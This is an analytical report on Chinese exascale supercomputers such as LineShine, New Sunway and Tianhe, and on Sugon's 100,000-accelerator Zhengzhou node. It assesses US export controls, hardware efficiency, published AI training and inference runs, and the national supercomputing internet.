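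Work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023, when the Shenzhen center had been on the Entity List for two years and the much stricter rules of October 2022 were already in force. The machine was in place about two years later. It is the kind of machine that the 2022 supercomputer rule was meant to prevent. Its FP64 peak is 27 times the rule's threshold, and with a footprint of about 333 square meters, it almost certainly fits within the rule's volume limit.

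Leading in FP64 does not mean leading in AI, as commentators often point out. Harold wrote in *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs* that China reached first place "with scale, not AI efficiency", and experts told Reuters much the same. But this is a poor defence of the original 2015 listings, which concerned suspected work on nuclear explosives, because that work mostly needs FP64. Nobody has shown that LineShine does such work, but if the aim was to keep China from having the computing power for it, LineShine's low HPL-MxP score is irrelevant.

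The delay is a better argument for the controls. Before its own listing, Sugon had planned to deliver the Shenzhen center's exascale machine in 2022. LineShine arrived in 2025 and entered the TOP500 in 2026, three or four years late. The controls probably caused much of that delay, though engineering problems often delay large computers, and Sugon might have missed its date anyway.

The delay applies to one center rather than China as a whole. New Sunway reportedly passed an exaflop in March 2021, over a year before Frontier entered service, and according to Morgan, Tianhe-3 had done so by late 2021. The builders of both machines probably received most of the chips before the rules tightened, so LineShine is the better test of what the 2022 controls could do.

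The evidence on power is more mixed. LineShine delivers about 15 percent fewer gigaflops per watt than El Capitan on HPL and slightly fewer than Frontier, a machine from 2022. But it is twice as efficient as Aurora, which uses Intel chips, and more than eight times as efficient as TaihuLight. With El Capitan's efficiency, LineShine would have needed 36 megawatts for its HPL run, six fewer than it used. Even if it ran at full power all year, the extra electricity would cost about $4 million at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, a small sum for a government that wants the machine for weapons or aircraft design.

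The difference is much larger at low precision. If each machine draws about the same power on HPL-MxP as on HPL, El Capitan does three times as much low-precision work per megawatt as LineShine. A machine with JUPITER Booster's Nvidia chips and LineShine's HPL score would reach about 17 exaflops on HPL-MxP, more than twice LineShine's result. That gap is a rough estimate of the low-precision performance the Shenzhen center lost by not having such chips.

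However, the controls may not have caused all of that loss. The designers chose to build a CPU-only machine with strong FP64, and the interatomic potentials team also used another Chinese exascale system with accelerators. LineShine's low-precision speed is limited by its own design, so it does not show the limit of Chinese chipmaking.

The claim that the controls made LineShine expensive is plausible but hard to test without a public price. Morgan argues that Chinese builders accept hot, bulky and costly machines because they have to rely on SMIC. LineShine is not bulky, at about 60 percent of El Capitan's footprint. Its chips could still have been very expensive if many were defective, and a project of this size could go ahead despite that waste. The processors contain about 91,000 dies. If only 20 dies on each silicon wafer worked, the whole machine would take about 4,500 wafers. That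 is about a tenth of one month's capacity at SMIC, which SemiAnalysis estimated at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 for chips at 7 nanometers and below.

This makes LineShine weak evidence about the supply of AI chips. A state can build one prestigious machine even with poor yields, using a small share of one factory's monthly output. Companies that train large models need far more chips every year, at a price they can afford. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity would stop limiting production of a different product, Huawei's AI chips. If that happened, it would be a more serious problem for the controls than a first place on the TOP500.

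Xinhua's claim that sanctions were the catalyst is also only partly right. It fits the defense university's Matrix-2000 accelerator but not TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors years before its center was listed. China was already trying to replace American processors and probably would have continued without the later listings, though perhaps with less money and urgency.

The controls may have had the most effect on the LX2's fast memory. The LX2 has 32 gigabytes of HBM, while an H200 with about the same FP64 speed has 141. Fugaku also has 32 gigabytes per node, but each node has only about an eighteenth of the LX2's arithmetic speed. Zhang and colleagues found the memory beside each cluster far too small for the working data of large-scale AI training, and Wang and colleagues had to reorganize their earthquake program to save space. The designers may have preferred small, fast memory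 backed by plenty of ordinary memory, but a shortage of HBM would explain the choice equally well.

LineShine needed more than 360,000 stacks of HBM. If a foreign company made them, the claim of complete self-reliance is false, and the supplier may have needed a US licence. If a Chinese company made them, China can produce a component that every leading AI accelerator needs, which would be a greater setback for the controls than the LX2.

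## Have these machines trained large AI models?

Chinese researchers have run very large AI models on New Sunway and LineShine at more than an exaflop, but mostly for minutes or hours, to measure speed. Developers describe only one large model as fully trained. It has about a billion parameters and predicts how atoms interact. None of the published demonstrations produced a finished language model.

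A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, every processor runs part of a batch of data through the model and works out how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors. The processors then combine these changes, called gradients, over the network and update the parameters. All steps take about the same time, so researchers can measure the speed by running only a few. Training a useful model, however, usually takes thousands of steps, and its developers have to check that the errors fall.

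### The 174-trillion-parameter claim

In *BaGuaLu*, Ma, He and colleagues (2022) described software for training a single model across the whole New Sunway machine. They ran a 14.5-trillion-parameter model at just over one exaflop, and wrote that the software "has the capability to train" one of 174 trillion. The 14.5-trillion figure comes from a speed test, while the 174-trillion figure is mainly about what fits in memory. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* went further than the paper, reporting that the scientists had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters.

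Common training methods keep about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, to store the parameter itself, its gradient and the running averages that steady the updates. A model with 174 trillion parameters therefore needs 2.8 petabytes, or 29 gigabytes on each of the 96,000 nodes in the run. Fitting a model this large into memory is hard, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything.

The number of parameters is also a poor measure of the computing involved, because BaGuaLu trains mixture-of-experts models. These contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of data to only a few of them. Adding experts therefore adds parameters but hardly any arithmetic. Another Chinese team pretrained a ten-trillion-parameter model in ten days on only 512 GPUs.

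BaGuaLu's speed is the more impressive result because more than 37 million cores had to work together on one model. The nodes have a combined FP16 peak of about 5.3 exaflops, so utilization was about 19 percent. The percentage is approximate because the software used more than one number format.

### A materials model on LineShine and CNIS

The best-documented case is in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their model, MatRIS-MoE, is also a mixture of experts. It uses the positions of a group of atoms to predict their energy and the forces on them, about a hundred times faster than the quantum calculations it learned from. The team ran it on LineShine and on CNIS, an accelerator machine whose site and maker they do not name.

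The team recorded the headline speeds with a version that has 11.5 billion parameters, which it never finished training. That version reached 1.20 exaflops on LineShine, or 24 percent of the machine's FP32 peak, and 1.05 exaflops on CNIS, or 36 percent. Zhou and colleagues fully trained only the smallest version, which has 1.09 billion parameters and uses about 190 million of them at a time. They cited limits on time and computing.

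On a test of strained molecules, that small model's average error was 0.85 kilocalories per mole, compared with 0.93 for UMA, a leading model of the same kind. UMA did better on some other tests, including one of small molecules. The team does not say which machine trained the small model or how long the training took.

The large version ran for 1,000 steps on each machine. Based on the published step times, the run took about two and a half hours on LineShine and 47 minutes on CNIS. LineShine's steps took longer partly because its batches were nearly four times as large. The LineShine run covered 3 to 6 percent of the 473 million atomic arrangements in the training data, depending on which of the team's figures one uses.

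The speeds above also exclude start-up time. LineShine took 24 minutes to connect its processes and load the software, and CNIS took 18. With that time included, LineShine averaged 1.03 exaflops and CNIS 0.76.

Zhou and colleagues report that the large MatRIS-MoE trained at about 3,200 times the throughput of UMA, which took 21 days to train on 256 Nvidia H200s. They calculate throughput by multiplying the data processed per day by the number of active parameters. The large MatRIS-MoE has 58 times as many active parameters as UMA and processed about 55 times as much data per day, on 160 times as many processors. Counting parameters is reasonable because a bigger model needs more arithmetic for each sample, but the 3,200-fold ratio does not measure how much sooner a chemist would get a finished model.

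The results don't carry over directly to language models, which are usually trained in 16-bit formats. A force is the rate at which energy changes as an atom moves, so training on forces means differentiating twice, and the team kept FP32 to preserve accuracy. Switching to 16-bit formats doubles the LX2's peak speed but makes CNIS's accelerators seven times as fast. CNIS would therefore probably train a language model faster, although it came second here.

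### A satellite-image model on LineShine

Zhang and colleagues reported a higher speed on LineShine, 1.54 exaflops, with a 6.3-billion-parameter model that reconstructs heavily compressed satellite images. Satellites photograph the Earth repeatedly, so a model trained on old images can fill in much of the detail that compression removed. The team used 20,480 nodes and BF16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but low precision, and reached 15.7 percent utilization.

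The 1.54-exaflop figure is an average over the last ten steps of a 20-step run. At that speed and batch size, a step takes about six seconds, so the average covers roughly one minute of training. The paper also gives a peak of 2.16 exaflops, but this excludes the time nodes spent communicating and reading data.

The team trained for slightly longer in another experiment. They started with a pretrained model and continued training it on satellite data, once on the full machine and once on four nodes. The full-machine run reached a given error level in 50 steps, while the four-node run had not reached it after more than 5,000. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that training on the whole machine improves learning as well as speed.

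The comparison is less striking than it looks because the full machine seems to have processed far more data, so it would be expected to learn more. If each node handled as much data per step as in the speed test, 50 steps on the full machine covered about 12.6 billion tokens (small pieces of data, here parts of images), about 50 times the 0.25 billion covered by 5,000 steps on four nodes.

Some version of the model works. The team trained a standard classifier to recognize types of land cover, first on original images and then on reconstructions from files about 6,000 to 18,000 times smaller. Its average precision fell by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points. The dataset had only 896 images, and the team does not say whether the full-machine run produced the model they tested.

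### Running language models on Tianhe

The Tianhe work involves running finished models (inference), which is much easier than training because the machine calculates no gradients and needs only about two bytes per parameter in FP16. Lu and colleagues, who worked on the MT-3000's matrix routines as part of this project, ran Llama language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta had trained and released these models, so the Tianhe team did not have to train anything.

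Inference has two stages. The processor first reads the whole prompt at once, doing a lot of arithmetic for each parameter it fetches. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, fetching the parameters again for each token. A seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes in FP16, which an MT-3000 can read about nine times a second and an H100 about 240 times. Lu and colleagues assigned the two stages to separate groups of processors, with a buffer between them, so that slow writing would not delay the reading of new prompts.

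On the seven-billion-parameter model, the MT-3000 system's reported throughput was 62 to 73 percent higher than that of two Nvidia V100S GPUs and 67 to 84 percent higher than that of an A800. But the comparison matched systems by total peak speed, and a V100S is about four times as fast as an MT-3000, so two V100S cards would be compared with roughly eight MT-3000s. The result shows that the Tianhe chips made good use of their peak speed, although a single one is still much slower than a single GPU.

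The team also found that the 70-billion-parameter model ran steadily on Tianhe but typically failed on the GPUs. The GPUs probably had too little memory. The model needs 140 gigabytes for its parameters, while two V100S cards have 64 gigabytes in total and eight MT-3000s have about 640.

### Has a national center trained a language model?

The technical papers do not settle this. *LineShine*, a journal article about the machine, lists full-machine applications in fluid dynamics, neuroscience, biomedicine and Earth observation, but no language model. Other AI work at the centers is tied to simulation. For example, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the Wuxi and Shenzhen centers, combine AI with a numerical weather model in *Exascale Hybrid Numerical-AI Ensembles for Operational Flood-Season Forecasting in East Asia*.

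This is weak evidence that no center has trained one. Papers written for the Gordon Bell Prize usually focus on scientific results and record speeds, and a company that rents time at a center has little reason to publish. A center could also have announced a language model without publishing a technical paper.

A public research supercomputer can train a large AI model. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) describes how a French team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the national supercomputer Jean Zay. Training took about three months and 574,564 H100-hours, equivalent to running about 266 GPUs around the clock. This used about 5 percent of the H100-hours that Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s can provide in a year.

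Chinese accelerators can also train language models. *SpikingBrain* reports training on a cluster of MetaX GPUs, though it calls stable and efficient training on non-Nvidia hardware a major challenge. According to Zhang and colleagues, another team trained a satellite-image model with 14.7 billion parameters on 512 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Their own model is less than half that size. LineShine is therefore an unusual place to train a model of this size.

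### What slows training down

Zhang and colleagues compare their run with others on large machines. The table gives some of their examples.

| Model | Processors | Sustained exaflops | Utilization (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 175 billion parameters | 12,288 Nvidia A100s | 2.17 | 55 |
| Language, 60 billion | 6,144 Nvidia H100s | 1.42 | 23 |
| Climate, 10 billion | 65,536 AMD MI250X units | 4.10 | about 16 |
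| Satellite images, 6.3 billion | 40,960 LX2s | 1.54 | 16 |
| Cosmology, 7 million | 16,384 Fujitsu A64FXs | 0.002 | 2 |

LineShine did about as much useful work as 6,144 H100s running at modest efficiency. Its utilization was normal for a scientific model on a supercomputer and far below that of the best language-model run. It was much higher than the utilization achieved on the A64FX, the CPU in Fugaku, but the cosmology model run on that chip was tiny, which makes high utilization harder to reach.

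Most of the loss happens inside each node. The full machine ran at 76 percent of a single node's speed multiplied by the number of nodes, so a single node must have reached only about 21 percent of its peak. The same processors reached 72 percent of peak on HPL-MxP, which consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. Training mixes such multiplications with many short operations that leave the matrix units idle.

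The LX2's fast memory (HBM) delivers data quickly enough. To reach its FP16 peak, the chip must perform about 60 operations per byte it reads from HBM, compared with about 295 for an H100. But each LX2 has only 32 gigabytes of HBM, split into 4-gigabyte pieces. The satellite-image model needs about 100 gigabytes for its parameters, gradients and running averages, not counting the intermediate results of each step. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to keep most of this data in slow memory and choose what to put in HBM. Their choices cut the time per step on one node from 51 seconds to 26.

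New Sunway and Tianhe have a different problem, since all their main memory is slow. Some parts of training, such as updating the parameters, do very little arithmetic on each number, so memory speed limits how fast they run. An H100 reads its memory about 11 times as fast as the SW26010-Pro and 28 times as fast as the MT-3000.

Further work on the matrix routines, communication and scheduling cut the satellite team's step time to 5 seconds, about a tenth of the original. Internal bookkeeping in PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models, had been taking up 24 percent of the running time. PyTorch was designed mainly for GPUs, whose long calculations hide such delays. Zhang and colleagues moved the bookkeeping to a separate thread, which reduced the overhead to 2 percent.

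The materials team had to write a replacement for a GPU feature that lets communication continue during calculation. In each group of 38 cores, they assigned 32 to arithmetic, five to communication and one to the operating system. Their improvements made training five times as fast on LineShine but only 2.9 times as fast on CNIS, which runs software compatible with AMD's GPU tools, so the untuned program had suited CNIS better. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise identifies mature software as the decisive advantage of Nvidia's GPUs.

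A larger batch gives each node more to calculate before it has to share its gradients. The satellite-image model used batches of about 252 million tokens, while the language models in the comparison used between 4 and 20 million. With a batch of 12.5 million tokens, each LineShine node would do a twentieth as much arithmetic per step but have just as much gradient data to exchange. Developers can't use very large batches for every model, because beyond some size extra data barely improves each update.

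Zhou and colleagues measured this effect. With the batch size fixed, training on all of LineShine was only about four times as fast as training on an eighth of it. Training a language model on the full machine would therefore probably run well below 1.54 exaflops.

Even with perfect software, the LX2 would be much slower than an H100 at FP16. Lockwood (2026) writes in *ISC'26 recap* that LineShine does not support 8-bit arithmetic, but Zhang and colleagues list 960 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second. Both could be right if Lockwood meant floating-point arithmetic, which is the usual choice for 8-bit training. Integer arithmetic is more useful for running trained models.

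### Could CPUs with matrix units replace GPUs?

Jack Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka wrote a 2026 paper titled *Do We Still Need GPUs?* Matsuoka works at RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that runs Fugaku, and cites the paper in a report discussed below. Others have argued in more detail that CPUs might be enough, especially since LineShine appeared.

A GPU is fast at AI mainly because of its matrix units. Designers can put similar circuits in a CPU, so that programs don't have to copy data between two kinds of processor. Tom's Hardware adds that CPUs can combine HBM with large amounts of ordinary memory, that they run irregular programs better, and that one machine can handle both simulation and AI. Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for using CPUs in scientific AI, where preparing data and managing storage can be a large part of the work.

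Lockwood notes that an LX2 should waste less capacity than a GPU when matrices are small, as they often are in scientific programs. Each LX2 thread fills its own block of results, whereas many GPU threads cooperate on one matrix multiplication. He suspects that this design also uses more energy per operation and suits the huge matrices of language models less well.

In *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (2020), Domke, Vatai and colleagues, including Matsuoka, surveyed scientific software and past computing jobs and warned against too much enthusiasm for matrix units. They accepted the case for the units in deep learning but doubted how much other scientific programs would gain, so the paper is not an argument against training AI on CPUs.

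The case for CPUs is strongest for inference. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) argues that memory bandwidth limits how fast a busy system generates tokens. LineShine's processors can read HBM at a combined 181 petabytes per second, as fast as about 54,000 H100s, while its peak FP16 arithmetic speed matches only about 11,000.

The small size of the HBM makes that bandwidth harder to use. Matsuoka estimates that a leading open model with 744 billion parameters needs about 750 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter, not counting space for users' conversations. That would fill ten H100s or 24 LX2s, and the LX2s would have to pass data between far more pieces of memory. Still, Matsuoka points out that the state does not have to recover the cost of its machines from customers, so it could offer open models at prices a company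 could not match.

Power use is a more serious objection to training AI models on LineShine than the weakness at low precision that Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* emphasizes. If training draws as much power as HPL, the 20,480 nodes in the satellite-image run used about 38 megawatts. The 6,144 H100s that nearly matched them would draw 4.3 megawatts at full power, and perhaps twice that with the rest of their servers and cooling. LineShine would then need more than four times as much electricity for the same training. A state might accept this for a few scientific models, but it would be a heavy burden for a company that trains models all year.

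CPUs may not have to be slow at AI, since designers could give more of the chip to 16-bit arithmetic and less to FP64. CPUs with matrix units are evidently good enough for scientific models with several billion parameters. Judging by LineShine, GPUs or similar accelerators look very hard to replace for the largest language models.

### From hours to months

A run of an hour or two shows that the processors, network and software can carry out every part of a training step together, and roughly how fast. The longest of these demonstrations, the materials team's 1,000 steps on LineShine, took about 10²² operations. That is about a ninth of the arithmetic used to train Lucie, a small language model, which took about 10²³ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token.

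Hardware failures matter little in a short test, but they would matter in a long training run. If each node failed once in ten years on average, a machine with 20,480 nodes would lose one about every four hours. LineShine's HPL run lasted about four and a half hours, so failures are probably not much more frequent than one in that time, but nobody has published the actual rate.

After a failure, engineers normally restart from the last saved copy of the model. If each restart took 24 minutes, as start-up did for the materials team, restarting would take up almost a tenth of the machine's time. If engineers saved a copy every hour, they would also have to repeat about half an hour of work per failure, which would take up roughly another tenth. Spare nodes and faster restarts would reduce these losses, and engineers would need both working before they began a run of several months.

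Training can also go wrong while the machine keeps running. The model's error may suddenly rise after weeks of progress, or a faulty chip may return wrong numbers without stopping. Very large batches are another risk. Using 1 percent of their data, Zhou and colleagues found that raising the batch size from 512 atomic arrangements to as many as 4,096 increased the final error in energy by less than 10 percent. But their LineShine run used batches of about 15,000, and they did not publish a test of how well the model learns at that size.

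Training for three months on all of LineShine would also shut out every other user, including the fluid dynamics and neuroscience teams that the center advertises. Using part of the machine would be more practical, with fewer failures and less communication between nodes. Zhang and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter model on 4,096 nodes, about a fifth of LineShine, at 0.295 exaflops. At that speed, the same nodes could do all the arithmetic needed to train Lucie in about four days, though the smaller batches of a language model would slow them down. A shortage of computing power is therefore a poor explanation for why LineShine's published results don't include a small language model.

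## How large are the state's new accelerator clusters?

The largest AI cluster announced by any Chinese state computing site is in Zhengzhou. It is the core node of the national supercomputing internet, a platform that rents out capacity from many sites. Sugon built the cluster and says it contains 100,000 Chinese accelerators. If each is as fast as those in CNIS, the accelerator machine used in the MatRIS-MoE work, the node has about 47,500 H100-equivalents. That is more than four times LineShine's total and about a quarter of what xAI's Colossus had in early 2025. The largest run with published details used 45,056 accelerators, so the technical evidence covers less than half of the machine.

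### From 30,000 accelerators to 100,000

The node began trial operation on February 5, 2026, with over 30,000 accelerators, and had 60,000 by April 14, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026), which relied on the state broadcaster. Ma's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026), published in China Daily, attributes the same April figure to Sugon.

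Henan's governor and Sugon's chairman formally opened the node on July 9, according to 赵 (2026), *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线！*. The next day, Sugon announced that the machine, called Sugon 8000 or Dengfeng, was complete at 100,000 cards (今日热点网, *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代*, 2026). A "card" here normally means one accelerator.

The last column of the table assumes that every accelerator matches those in CNIS, at 470 trillion FP16 operations per second.

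| Date in 2026 | Reported accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | over 30,000 | 14,300 |
| April 14 | 60,000 | 28,500 |
| July 10 | 100,000 | 47,500 |

The dates imply about 450 new accelerators a day in both periods, a plausible rate for continuous installation. But the July figure comes from the company that built the machine, and most later reports seem to repeat it. Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026), citing another newspaper, reported only that the node could provide more than 100,000 cards.

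China's state planning agency was more cautious. On July 31 its spokesperson said "数万张" (tens of thousands) of Chinese AI chips were in stable operation at the node, according to *国家发改委“点名”郑州超算互联网核心节点* (赵, 2026). The phrase normally suggests fewer than 100,000. The spokesperson may have been speaking loosely, or engineers may still have been testing part of the machine three weeks after its official completion.

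Later reports make the higher figure more likely. In September, *国家超算互联网核心节点，央视《超级工程》开播* (赵, 2026) described a machine with more than 100,000 accelerators and 1,600 kilometers of cable. In October, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reported that over 20 applications had run on the full system. In July, Sugon had claimed only that more than 70 applications had scaled to 10,000 cards.

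The Henan television report *依托国家超算互联网核心节点 筑牢数智河南底座* (大象新闻, 2026) equated the machine's peak speed with all of humanity calculating for 200 years, which allows a rough check on that speed. Eight billion people each doing one calculation per second would do about 5 × 10¹⁹ calculations in that time. A machine that did that many in one second would run at about 50 exaflops, close to the 47 exaflops that 100,000 CNIS accelerators would reach in FP16. The broadcaster didn't explain its calculation, so the match could be a coincidence.

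The same broadcast put Henan province's total at 60 exaflops, including more than 20 at a China Unicom data center. That leaves less than 40 for the node and everything else in the province. The provincial total may predate the last deliveries, or it may combine figures measured in different number formats.

### The scaleX design

The node uses Sugon's scaleX design, which packs accelerators unusually tightly. Each cabinet holds 640 accelerators, and 16 cabinets form a cluster of 10,240, according to Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* (2025). Sugon showed the first of these clusters in Kunshan in December 2025. A machine with 100,000 accelerators would need about 157 cabinets.

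Sugon said one cluster reaches "over 5 EFLOPS", or about 490 teraflops per accelerator, but did not specify the number format. A CNIS accelerator peaks at 470 teraflops in FP16, 65.5 in FP32 and 32.7 in FP64. If Sugon's accelerators are similar, the company was almost certainly counting 16-bit operations, and the cluster would reach only about a third of an exaflop in FP64.

Such dense cabinets are hard to cool. *算力，凭什么“选中”郑州？* (师 and 郭, 2026), a Henan Daily article, describes servers submerged in a fluorinated liquid that boils at 50 degrees Celsius. The vapor carries the heat to equipment that transfers it to water from a nearby lake. According to Pandaily, a scaleX cluster can use as little as 4 percent more power than its computing equipment alone.

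Sugon has not published the machine's power consumption. It says the cooling can handle cabinets in the megawatt range. If all 157 cabinets drew one megawatt each, the total would be roughly 160 megawatts, but the machine may draw far less.

The cabinets communicate through scaleFabric, a network that Sugon spent three years developing. It lets one server read or write another's memory without involving the other's processor. Pandaily reports a speed of 400 gigabits per second and a delay of less than a microsecond. Sun Wei, an engineer at the node, told 师 and 郭 that a single network manages all 100,000 cards.

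If Sun is right, one training job could in principle use the whole machine. Ten separate clusters in the same hall would have the same peak speed but would be much less useful for training one large model. The reports of full-system runs support Sun's account, but they are mostly about scientific simulations. In many simulations, each processor exchanges data mainly with a few neighbors, while training regularly combines results from the whole machine. Nobody has published a training run on all 100,000 accelerators.

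师 and 郭 also wrongly called the machine the world's only single cluster of 100,000 cards. Colossus had about twice as many cards in early 2025, and they were faster.

Some of the accelerators may differ from those in CNIS. Sugon's announcement mentions "Hygon and other" Chinese chips, and 快科技's *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线* (2026) notes that scaleX can combine cards from several brands. If a large share of the cards were slower, the estimate of 47,500 H100-equivalents would be too high. But the "over 5 exaflops" figure suggests that at least the original scaleX cluster used accelerators about as fast as those in CNIS.

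The node would also be very fast at simulation. With 100,000 CNIS accelerators, its FP64 peak would be about 3.3 exaflops, higher than LineShine's or El Capitan's. It would have to sustain 67 percent of that peak on HPL to match LineShine's score, while El Capitan sustains 64 percent of its own peak. China may therefore have a second machine that could compete for first place on the TOP500, although Sugon has not published an HPL result for it.

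### Is CNIS part of the Zhengzhou machine?

*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes the CNIS cluster but does not identify its site or makers. The cluster has 5,632 nodes, each with two 64-core processors and eight accelerators, for a total of 45,056 accelerators. Their combined FP16 peak is 21.2 exaflops, or about 21,400 H100-equivalents.

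Each accelerator has 64 gigabytes of HBM, which it can read at 1.8 terabytes per second. Compared with an H100, it has a little under half the FP16 speed, slightly more than half the memory bandwidth and four-fifths of the memory. Unlike the MT-3000, it has enough bandwidth for its arithmetic speed. It needs about 260 operations per byte to reach its FP16 peak, while an H100 needs 295.

The evidence strongly suggests, but does not prove, that CNIS is Sugon and Hygon hardware in Zhengzhou. The best evidence is a remark by 师 and 郭 that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology had used 45,000 cards of the Sugon machine for atomic-level simulation, with better accuracy than comparable foreign models. The MatRIS-MoE team, most of whom belong to that institute, used 45,056 accelerators to train a model that predicts how atoms interact and beat foreign models on some tests.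 The newspaper called the work simulation rather than training, but it may have been simplifying for a general audience.

The timing fits too. The team described CNIS in April 2026, when the Zhengzhou node was growing from 30,000 accelerators to 60,000. A "full machine" of 45,056 would be about the right size for a run during that expansion.

The hardware also matches in several ways:

- The processors are "CISC-based", a description that fits the x86 family. Hygon makes x86 server processors under its AMD licence.
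- The accelerators run software compatible with ROCm, AMD's programming tools for GPUs. Hygon's accelerators in the older ORISE machine also run programs written for AMD's GPU interface.
- The network is "InfiniBand-like", which is also how Sugon describes scaleFabric. Each CNIS node has four 400-gigabit connections, the speed that Sugon advertises.

No single one of these details would identify the machine, because other Chinese companies make accelerators and many networks run at 400 gigabits per second. Together with the newspaper's account, though, they make it unlikely that this is a different machine. Otherwise, the same institute would have to have used both the roughly 45,000 accelerators in Zhengzhou and a second, unreported machine of almost exactly that size.

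A scaleX cabinet holds the equivalent of 80 eight-accelerator nodes, so 5,632 nodes would fill 70.4 cabinets, which is not a whole number. The team divided its work among groups of 64 accelerators and tested it on fractions of the machine down to an eighth, so it may have left some accelerators idle to make the numbers divide evenly. Seventy-one full cabinets would hold 45,440 accelerators, 384 more than the team used.

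If the inference is right, Hygon has made considerable progress since ORISE. CNIS's accelerators are more than four times as fast as ORISE's, which reach about seven teraflops in FP64. It would also mean that Sugon obtained a lot of fast memory. The capacity and speed of each accelerator's memory are consistent with four stacks of HBM2e, so 100,000 accelerators would need about 400,000 stacks, slightly more than LineShine. Neither Sugon's announcement nor the MatRIS-MoE paper identifies the memory's supplier or the factory that made the accelerators.

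### Who runs the node, and is it part of the listed center?

Sugon runs the national platform under government direction. The platform's privacy policy, 超算互联网's *隐私政策声明*, lists a Sugon computing-services company as its operator. In 今日热点网's *中科曙光亮相欧洲，展示前沿AI基础设施“中国方案* (2026), Sugon also says that it operates the network. China's science ministry guided construction, according to Ma.

The legal owner of the accelerators is less clear. The governor's role at the opening suggests that Henan province has a stake in the project, but doesn't show who paid for the hardware. Sugon could own the machine or run it for a public body.

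The node appears to be separate from the national supercomputing center in Zhengzhou, which the United States listed in 2021. 中新网's *国家超算互联网核心节点在河南郑东新区正式上线运行* (2026) places the node in Zhengdong New District. The center is closely tied to Zhengzhou University, which built most of it and signed a 2021 contract for its network security (郑州大学, 2021). 师 and 郭 also treat the node and the center as two institutions with different staff and machines. The center has an older system called Songshan, and its director, Shang Jiandong, did not speak for the node.

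This is good evidence of separate management, but it doesn't rule out shared ownership, staff or network connections. The center also has its own AI projects. It released Kunshu with a provincial geological institute, and Shi and Guo call it China's first large geological model based on a domestic supercomputer. They don't say whether the center trained Kunshu from scratch or adapted an existing model.

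The distinction matters little for American export controls. Sugon and Hygon are each on the Entity List, and those restrictions apply wherever the machine is located. The October 2022 supercomputer rule would probably apply too, because five cabinets of CNIS accelerators would exceed its threshold of 100 petaflops in FP64 and easily fit within its volume limit.

The node is open to universities, companies and individuals. 赵 reported at the opening that each new user received 200 card-hours, ten million tokens of model use and 500 gigabytes of storage. The 200 card-hours are enough for a small experiment and equal about seven seconds of computing on all 100,000 cards. Teams that contribute AI projects can apply for access to about 1,000 cards.

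Many users need far less than the whole machine, and for them a reliable share of it matters more than its total size. An AI research institute in Henan, whose projects include a database for cancer treatment, told 师 and 郭 that one of its training runs used about 500 GPUs and 400,000 card-hours, which implies about a month of continuous work. The institute had previously rented commercial capacity, and its jobs often stopped when the provider took back the GPUs or other customers got ahead in the queue.

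In July, Sugon agreed to develop a second 100,000-card system with 北京科学智能研究院, a Beijing institute that works on AI for science.

### What the national platform pools

The national supercomputing internet brings together many separately run machines. *超算互联网白皮书* (2024), a white paper by the platform's consortium (超算互联网联合体), describes the aim as running China's existing supercomputing sites like an internet service, so that more people can use them and less capacity stands idle. Depei Qian of Beihang University led its expert group. SCNet, the platform's website, invites outside providers to join and sell their capacity, and offers them help with marketing and sales.

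Users submit jobs online, and the platform matches each job with suitable hardware, so users don't need to know where the machine is. They can pay for accelerator hours or for tokens from a model that the platform already runs. The platform can list many accelerators without being able to run one large job across all of them at once.

By July 2026 the platform had 3.5 million CPU cores and 250,000 GPU cards, up from over 200,000 cards in April. The Zhengzhou node added about 40,000 cards in that time, so it probably accounts for most of the growth. The node holds about two-fifths of the July total, leaving roughly 150,000 cards elsewhere.

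Converting those cards into H100-equivalents requires knowing their types. Sugon says several 10,000-card clusters are connected, and each would have nearly 5,000 H100-equivalents if it used CNIS accelerators. Other sites may have much older or slower cards. Providers may also reserve part of their hardware for their own users, which would prevent the platform from selling all of it at once.

Even if all 250,000 processors were identical and available, they could not work as one training machine. In ordinary training, processors must combine their gradients at every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the gradients take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, and sending them once between two cities over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take almost two minutes. The optimized MatRIS-MoE runs took about two seconds per step on CNIS and about eight on LineShine. Each CNIS node has 160 times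 the bandwidth of such a line, and thousands of nodes can exchange different parts of the gradients at the same time.

Distance adds a delay that more bandwidth can't remove. A researcher at a provincial academy told 师 and 郭 that data from Zhengzhou reaches most major Chinese cities within five milliseconds. That is fast enough for a person using a model online, but it is at least 5,000 times scaleFabric's delay inside the machine. Developers often split a large model across many accelerators, which must exchange intermediate results several times in every layer. If each of 400 exchanges took five milliseconds, the accelerators would wait two seconds for every batch they passed through the model.

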